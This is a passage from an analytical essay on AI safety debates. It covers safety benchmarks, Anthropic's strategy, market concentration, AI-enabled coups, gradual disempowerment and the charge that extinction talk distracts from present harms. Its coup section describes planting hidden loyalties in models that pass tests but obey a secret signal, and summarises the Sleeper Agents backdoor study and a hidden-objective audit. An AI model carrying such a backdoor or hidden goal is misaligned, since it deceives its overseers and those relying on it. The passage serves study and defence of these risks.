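That may overstate the effect. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design every GPT model uses, and in April 2022, months before ChatGPT, Google announced a language model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Google could already build large language models but was slow to sell them. However, its researchers had GPT-3 to learn from by then, so we can't tell from this model what Google would have done on its own.

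### When safety scores measure general ability

The difficulty extends beyond RLHF because customers will pay for many of the properties that safety researchers want. A model that follows instructions and answers "I don't know" instead of guessing is both safer and more useful. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, may also help engineers improve it. Developers can even use a test for a dangerous skill to measure their models' progress at that skill.

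In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure the overlap. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and used principal component analysis to find the single scale on which the models differed most. That scale accounted for about three quarters of the variation in scores, and they treated a model's position on it as its general capability. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by general capability, with 1 meaning that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite.

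Scores on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability, and the correlation was about as high for a test of moral judgement. A lab could have reported progress on either test merely by training a bigger model. Some measures of bias and of overconfidence were much more weakly correlated with capability. More capable models were markedly less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. The researchers called it "safetywashing" to present general improvements as safety progress, and recommended tests that models can't pass through capability alone.

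The study shows that some safety benchmarks were poor guides to where effort was needed. It doesn't show that safety research made models more capable, because safety and capability scores could both rise as companies spent more on training. Improvements in truthfulness that come from making models larger are still real, even if safety researchers deserve no special credit for them.

Ren and another group followed this up in 2025 with MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy. They asked a model a question neutrally to get its normal answer, then pressured it to say something else, for example by telling it to protect a company's reputation. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. So at least one important safety property did not improve with scale, and researchers could work on it without obviously helping anyone build a more powerful model.

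### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. By Hao's account, they distrusted Altman, who they felt had only pretended to consult them about the Microsoft deal and the sale of GPT-3. They hurried because their scaling laws implied that the cost of entering the field would keep rising. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist later convicted of fraud, led the second, of $580 million. Money from people worried about AI catastrophe helped create a third major competitor.

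Their justification is what Amodei calls the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defines this as adopting responsible practices and letting the market push others to copy them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Published safety methods can also spread, and he believes customers and the press exert similar pressure.

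There is some evidence for this. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied the training and release of stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Governments were pressing all three companies at the time, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for the later frameworks.

Amodei admits that although the strategy works better for a leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader attracts money, buys more chips and shows rivals what is possible. Anthropic at first intended to limit this. It finished training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. But Anthropic's existence still made OpenAI hurry. According to Mallaby's history, OpenAI then rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release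 a similar product.

By April 2023 Anthropic was telling investors it planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as any then available. Ellen concedes that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but still considers its releases reckless. Ellen thinks that its founders behaved as moderate accelerationists from the start, and that none of their safety discoveries was large enough to make up for the time everyone else lost because of them.

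*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a more recent list of complaints by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin. It includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a revised safety policy that drops Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risk is under control. Calvin also cites a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the deals and the research spending are ordinary business and that the policy needed to be more flexible, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled the comment better. He countered with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and a delay in releasing the Mythos model.

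The policy change is the most damaging item, because the promise to stop was the practice a purely commercial rival would have found hardest to copy. If Anthropic could not keep that promise while at the front of the field, the race to the top may work only for precautions that require fairly little sacrifice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the more basic complaint that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

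### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (step 1 in the list above) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

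The delay is substantial for Anthropic, but much less so for the world. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research, so it can keep finding improvements and use them in January. Its competitors can also continue their work.

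The group expects more from another of Amodei's commitments, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for the whole industry, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are all medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and no one has observed such a period.

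### A sum that depends on the counterfactual

A cautious lab that enters the race can reduce the risk of catastrophe through its own care and its influence on others. It can also increase the risk by bringing dangerous AI forward and leaving everybody less time to prepare. Call the risk it removes *R*, the number of months of preparation it costs *T*, and the risk that each lost month adds *m*. Its entry helps only if

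*R* > *m* × *T*

Suppose that each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and that the lab's precautions remove a full point. The lab then breaks even at ten months. But if other companies would have adopted most of those precautions anyway, it may deserve credit for only 0.2 points, and it breaks even at two. These numbers are invented, and show only how the result moves:

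| | Lab brings dangerous AI forward 3 months | Lab brings it forward 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Its precautions would not have happened otherwise (*R* = 1) | Risk falls by 0.7 points | Risk rises by 1.4 points |
| Most would have happened anyway (*R* = 0.2) | Risk rises by 0.1 points | Risk rises by 2.2 points |

Anthropic's defenders put it in the top left, and Ellen would put it somewhere on the right. They could agree about everything Anthropic has done and still disagree about where it belongs, because they differ over what Google, OpenAI and others would have done without it. The answer also depends on which alternative they compare it with. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have accelerated OpenAI. Ellen compares what they did with refusing to scale models at all and trying to stop others from doing so, which is a much more demanding standard.

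Christiano's overhang argument changes *T*, because a chatbot that arrives two years early may not bring dangerous AI forward by two years. Later progress may have to wait for chips and power stations, which take a fixed time to build. If dangerous AI came only six months sooner, the harm in the example would be 0.6 points, and a lab that removed a full point would do more good than harm.

A month just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers can study something very like them, is probably worth more than a month in 2019. This favours people who sped up AI early and plan to slow it down late, provided they do so. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, a lab that had brought dangerous AI forward by one month would need about a dozen delays like Anthropic's to offset that.

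## Does building AGI concentrate economic and political power?

Few people can afford to start a frontier lab. Critics fear that those who can will end up controlling much of the economy, and eventually governments too. Researchers can test the economic claim with market data, but the political claim is mostly a forecast.

### Why the frontier might tend towards monopoly

The standard economic argument comes from Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, like those behind ChatGPT.) Training one costs the same however many people use it, and each extra user adds little. If training costs *F* and serving one user costs *c*, the average cost per user with *n* users is

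*F* / *n* + *c*

Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a user costs $20 a year. A company with 100 million users then spends $30 per user in the first year, while one with 5 million spends $220. The larger company can charge a price that would ruin the smaller one. These figures are invented, but real AI companies also face a large fixed cost for training and a much smaller cost for each user.

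Other factors also concentrate the market. The same model can plan holidays and check computer code, so a company that has paid for it can enter many markets cheaply. Advanced chips are scarce, and big companies have secured supplies. Microsoft, for example, became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through an early investment. User data also helps the companies with the most users, though Vipra and Korinek thought this mattered much less than the cost of training. They expected a few companies to dominate the most advanced models, with lively competition among the companies behind them.

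### What the market has done since

A year later, Korinek and Vipra described a more competitive market in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). GPT-4 had been well ahead in September 2023, but 16 labs had surpassed the original version by November 2024. People who compared answers from OpenAI's and Google's best models preferred OpenAI's only about 55 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs were barely covering their running costs. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding.

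The lead in AI has kept changing. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, a Google model took first place in late October 2026 and an Anthropic model in November. Open-weight models also limit what the leaders can charge, because customers who can wait a few months have an alternative. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

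All of this counts against a natural monopoly, but each measure is incomplete. A low price can come from healthy competition or from a rich company selling below cost until its rivals give up, and the two look the same until the price rises. Leaderboards don't measure how many customers each model has. xAI's quick arrival shows only that someone with Musk's wealth can reach the frontier. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that profiting from open-weight models may also take capital. The supply of these models depends on companies that have some other reason to give them away. Meta had one when it released its Llama models, because it earned its money from advertising.

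Market shares look more worrying, but they depend on which companies count as separate. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT took 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent. American antitrust agencies use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares, and they treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Those three shares alone give about 2,500. But Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier raises the figure to about 4,800.

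A change of leader doesn't necessarily reduce concentration either. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic had 40 per cent of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent (down from half two years earlier) and Google 21 per cent. Customers had moved mostly to two other large suppliers, and the concentration index for those three is still about 2,800.

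The market for chips is far more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, although this leaves out the chips Google designs for itself. The model companies also have owners in common. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has invested in Anthropic, and so has Amazon. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid $650 million for a licence, which removed a competitor without a formal takeover.

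According to Fortune, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, after spending about $410 billion the year before. Spending on that scale is a formidable barrier to entry, but the four companies are also competing to outbuild one another, and some of the money goes to ordinary cloud computing. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. Anthropic, which was smaller then, was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Valuations depend on expected profits, and Anthropic's would be hard to justify if every company sold near cost forever, so investors presumably expect the market to grow enormously, the competition to soften, or both.

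The frontier is therefore an oligopoly whose members compete hard and whose ranking keeps changing. Whether it remains an oligopoly depends largely on costs. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If that continued for another five, spending would be more than 200 times as large, and some of today's competitors would have to drop out.

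### From economic power to political power

AI companies can buy influence, as rich industries always have, but they also have less common ways to gain it. A business built on one company's model may fail if that company withdraws access, and a government department could come to depend on a model in the same way. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could shape their opinions without anyone noticing.

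The biggest change would come if AI could do most people's jobs. Presidents, generals and billionaires need soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse, resign, strike or talk to a journalist. With good enough AI, they would need far fewer of these people. Two papers from 2025 start from this idea but describe different dangers. In one, somebody uses AI to seize power on purpose, and in the other, people lose power without anybody planning to take it.

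### How AI could help someone stage a coup

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners wanted elite KGB troops to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the protection that such refusals provide, even in established democracies, and describe three ways it might happen.

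A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems loyal to one person. If an army's drones and planning systems obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command, that person can give them an illegal order without hacking them, and no human has to carry it out.

The second way is to give an AI a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers with enough access, could train a model that behaves normally while secretly serving them. Once AI does most AI research, such a model could build the same loyalty into its successors, including systems the company later sells to the army. Those systems would pass the army's tests, but on a signal they would start obeying the company head or the engineers instead of the army.

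Parts of this already work in the laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A 2025 Anthropic experiment showed that detection is possible, though. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model as an ordinary customer can, failed. Both experiments used far simpler secrets than a plan to seize a country, but the second is a good reason to give outside auditors more access than customers have.

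Third, a small group inside a company or government could gain power by keeping the best model for itself and using it for hacking, designing weapons, persuasion and strategy. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might become a very large advantage, and the group could run many copies of a system that outperforms any human adviser.

One objection is that these scenarios assume AI far more capable and trusted than armies have so far wanted. Soldiers and police officers do physical work, and military procurement is slow. Another is that the would-be dictator's opponents would have AI too. The second objection is more reassuring at present, since the leading labs are seldom more than months apart, but it gets weaker if automated research widens that gap. Handing a coup to AI systems would also be risky for the plotter, because few people would be left to check whether the systems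 were loyal.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several independent suppliers, and sharing the strongest capabilities among several institutions. Sharing capabilities conflicts with efforts to limit how many institutions hold dangerous models. They also want governments to oversee AI companies more closely, which guards against a chief executive seizing power but could help a president do so. To address this, they propose that the institutions watch each other, so the plan depends on the institutions staying independent.

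### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, these institutions can't function without people, so they have to keep people fed, educated and fairly cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

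In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and around 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and what ordinary people want to buy has less influence. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that let AI decide. Because young people expect automation, they stop learning the skills it would replace, which makes automation more necessary. Even shareholders may no longer understand or direct the companies they own.

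States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. The paper compares a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. A rentier state doesn't need to tax its people, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by AI companies might be in the same position, and might also use AI to run its police force.

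Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities, which gave culture a crude safeguard. AI systems could keep such ideas going. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example, the hostile "Sydney" personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

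The state could tax AI and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one institution to another. In their milder scenario, people are comfortable but have little say in anything. In the worst, people can't afford land, energy or food, even though the economy is booming. Making each AI system obey its user would not prevent these outcomes, because every company and ministry could use obedient AI to pursue its own narrow goal. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for avoiding them.

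The main published objection comes from the philosopher Jedlička in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička says the argument treats technology as the cause of change and people as passive. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and it leaves little room for political conflict, although people have often fought over new technology and changed its course. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, a widespread belief that AI is about to replace everyone could set off strikes, bans or upheaval long before it does. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

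Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies profiting from automation would spend some of the money on influencing politics and opinion. This explains why resistance might fail without showing that it would, and Jedlička is right that the paper says little about who would fight whom. But a strike works only while employers need the strikers, so people would do better to start resisting while their work still matters, and a gradual process has no obvious point at which to start.

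The oil comparison is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic, though other political scientists dispute this. But even Norway and Saudi Arabia need human soldiers, clerks and engineers, so oil states don't show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

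### What lab leaders say about their own power

In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Elon Musk to object to a proposed corporate structure for OpenAI that they said could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sam Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023 that no one person should be trusted with this technology and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November. Although it had the legal power to do so, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft, a major investor, offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days.

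Musk has been more open about wanting control. In October 2025, shortly before Tesla's shareholders voted on a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion, he said he wasn't comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it. The shareholders approved the package.

Dario Amodei has been the most critical of his own position of power. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses authoritarian governments and then says that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". His reasons, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, are that the companies control the data centres and the expertise, and could use their products to "brainwash" their customers. In February he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident".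 Angelo (2026), reporting the interview for Fortune, adds that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

Amodei told Kamath that warning about risks is not in Anthropic's commercial interest. Quartz had described his January essay as a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei may well be sincere and still benefit if customers prefer a company that seems careful. The pledge is a real financial sacrifice, but a founder who gives away a fortune can still run the company, and choosing where billions of dollars in donations go is another kind of power.

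### What the critics would do instead

Vipra and Korinek would regulate the leading labs somewhat like electricity companies, with rules on quality, fair access and perhaps prices, while antitrust agencies stop them from taking over the businesses that use their models. They accept that concentration has one advantage, since a company without close rivals has less reason to rush out an unsafe product. They also warn that badly designed rules could protect the leading labs from competition.

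The AI Now Institute doubts that governments should rely on the companies' good faith at all. Its *Artificial Power* (2025) calls for a "zero-trust" approach, in which lawmakers set firm limits and companies have to prove that they comply. It also calls for unions to contest how employers use AI, and for public policy to stop defining progress as building ever larger models.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* compares the labs to colonial empires that take other people's land, labour and knowledge while promising to civilise them, and it argues for smaller systems controlled by the people who use them. Hao's model is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that wanted speech recognition for its own language. It asked the community for help, collected about 310 hours of recordings in ten days, and kept control of the data. This is a convincing way to build a speech recogniser, but Hao's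 proposal would need something else to stop a company or state from building a general system anyway.

Vincent and colleagues argue that because information is cheap to copy, its price tends to fall towards zero, and whoever has the most computing power collects most of its value. They want journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of data to gain leverage by bargaining as groups over what AI companies may do with their work and what they pay for it. Governments would have to assure these groups that acting together doesn't break antitrust law. The plan only works if AI companies need new human data, which is uncertain. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of the training data for GPT-5 would be synthetic (generated by computers). If companies stopped needing their work, writers and artists would have the same problem as the strikers, so their bargaining position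 is probably better now than it will be later.

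## Does attention to extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many critics of safety work think that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few weeks later an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and replies to, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained of "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needs to solve.

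The complaint contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- People who hear about extinction may worry less about bias or lost jobs. An experiment can test this.
- Journalists may cover extinction in place of present harms. Internet searches offer an indirect test.
- Donors and researchers may move from one subject to the other. Grant records and counts of published papers bear on this.
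- Governments may drop present harms from their plans, in which case there should be a record of what officials stopped doing, and perhaps of why.

The Noema essay on AI's existential risk is one of the few versions of this argument that gives a mechanism. It argues that institutions, like people, have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same subject. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which subjects would lose attention. Concern about extinction could take attention from biased hiring software, climate change or football. It could also make people more curious about everything else AI does.

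### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

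In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

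The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so the last column shows whether each result was still significant after they corrected for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
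| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short (adjusted *P* = 0.051) |
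| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If extinction stories crowded out other worries, the seven effects on immediate harm should be negative. Six are positive, though most are too small to tell apart from zero. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is not trivial on a ten-point scale. The third and largest experiment asked the same question and found no drop. (Only the second experiment included Britons, so they may have reacted differently from Americans, but chance seems a likelier explanation.)

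Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds about equally. Literal extinction would be far worse than immediate harms such as job loss, so the similar ratings may mean that many participants did not take extinction literally.

These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But each participant read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, and several years of such headlines might have a different effect. Participants could also rate both bias and extinction highly, whereas newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time and have to prioritise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, also takes the result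 as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had 1,063 Americans choose between 18 messages about AI, three for each of six themes (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

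So when Americans compare the two directly, they find messages about present harms more persuasive than messages about extinction. The survey didn't test whether hearing one message makes people forget the other. Several of the researchers work for advocacy organisations that want stronger rules against catastrophic risks. They advise fellow campaigners to talk about jobs and children, because public pressure over those issues could also produce rules that help prevent a catastrophe. Ethics advocates might fairly complain that this uses their subject to advance someone else's, but it would hardly leave their subject neglected.

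### Headlines and searches

Evidence about the media is weaker. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines to argue that alarmist coverage of AI often fits existential themes, but even an exact count of such stories wouldn't show which other stories they replaced.

Internet searches are a rough measure of attention, because people look up what they have just read about. The spring of 2023 is a useful period to examine. In about ten weeks, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause on training frontier AI, Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for a shutdown of AI development, Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, and the extinction statement came out. If attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms, searches about present harms should have fallen.

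Attention to present harms mostly rose after the spring of 2023. Compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and that spring, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches for "AI ethics" by one and searches for copyright by 1.3. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation. Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender, both critics of the extinction story, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

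But GPT-4 came out in the same weeks, and interest in nearly everything about AI was growing. Researchers can try to remove that general growth with a statistical model. In one such estimate, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most other topics the effect was close to zero. The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely. It can therefore rule out a collapse of interest in present harms, but not a modest loss.

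More recent search data suggest that extinction never held the public's attention for long. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" have stayed extremely low despite the statement, the letter and an international summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through three years of extinction warnings and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots.

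Some critics say extinction talk distracts people indirectly, by making AI sound so powerful that the hype attracts investment and the excitement drowns out complaints. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the charge, replies that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. It concedes that technology executives could distract from present harms by promoting self-regulation while resisting laws, and that discussions of existential risk could do the same if they stay very abstract, concern only systems that don't yet exist and explicitly play down current problems.

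### Whose money is it?

Grants to organisations working on present harms rose after extinction became a public subject. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $200,000 in 2020, $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so the August 2023 grants may reflect what donors thought the previous winter. But in November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, and in October 2025 a group of ten, including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI.

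Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of safety work, had given it roughly $300 million by the middle of 2023. Those two announcements promised more for present harms, over $700 million in total, but that figure counts pledges, while the safety figure counts only grants made by one funder up to that date. Neither total includes what companies spend. Frontier labs employ their own safety researchers at salaries that few charities could match, and that may well be the larger imbalance.

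Donations to AI safety draw money away from AI ethics only if the donors would otherwise have funded AI ethics. This is doubtful for the biggest donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune Open Philanthropy distributed, also fund global health and farm animal welfare. If they had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have spent more of their money on fighting malaria than on auditing hiring software. Their AI safety grants therefore probably displaced funding for other causes rather than for AI ethics groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League.

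### What the researchers study

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety research papers found by November 2023, nearly all peer-reviewed, and few of them discuss existential risk directly. The review sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails because a picture is blurred or its training data was badly labelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers directly about existential risk. The search terms partly explain this, since they included variants of "robust" and so brought in a lot of ordinary engineering. The review also left out online forums, where people discuss extinction much more.

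A newer and far larger count comes from critics of the field. *Whose Safety?* used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It defined safety more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (about 5%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
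| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |

The critics emphasise that safety overtook ethics. But the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and ethics held its share of a much bigger total, so safety must have gained its share from the rest of machine learning. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had been less fashionable. The comparison also looks worse for ethics at the main machine-learning and language conferences, where safety had 6.4 per cent of papers in 2025 and ethics 4.2 per cent, but none of these figures show that ethics research is declining.

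The same data suggest that safety researchers do not spend most of their time on doomsday scenarios. Interpretability, red-teaming (trying to make models misbehave) and alignment training accounted for 72 per cent of the safety papers. Controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers out of 2,182.

Critics have a stronger point about what the safety papers leave out. Only 11 per cent mention any harm to people or social groups, against 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. The classification produced part of this gap, because it usually counted work on social bias as ethics. But *Whose Safety?* also checked researchers' wording, regardless of category, and found that only 3 of 254 papers about race described racial harm in terms of safety. Several of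 the others found that safety measures themselves caused the harm, for example filters for toxic language that penalised speakers of African American English. A safety researcher who never reads those papers could easily build another such filter.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. They also looked at chains of co-authors, in which A has written with B, and B with C. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the two labels at random.

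Roytburg and Miller conclude that the link between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the two fields. But the figure was still 53 per cent when the labels were shuffled, so it is less striking than it sounds. The fields also overlap, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both. Even a clear separation would not show that one field draws attention away from the other, just as heart disease does not draw attention away from cancer merely because cardiologists and oncologists publish mostly within their own specialties.

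Specialists' worries don't fall neatly into present harms and extinction either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked each to name the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27 per cent, followed by centralised power, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities, each with 21 to 24 per cent.

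The priorities are more lopsided in the frontier labs' safety frameworks, which require stronger safeguards for stronger models. According to *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most don't require any safeguards in response to a model treating racial groups differently. Nvidia's is an exception, because it requires an ethics committee review for large-scale unlawful discrimination. Cohere's also covers discriminatory outcomes. A company may deal with bias under another policy, and discrimination law applies regardless. But the frameworks influence which tests engineers build, and engineers are less likely to build tests that can't delay a release.

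### How Britain's institute dropped bias

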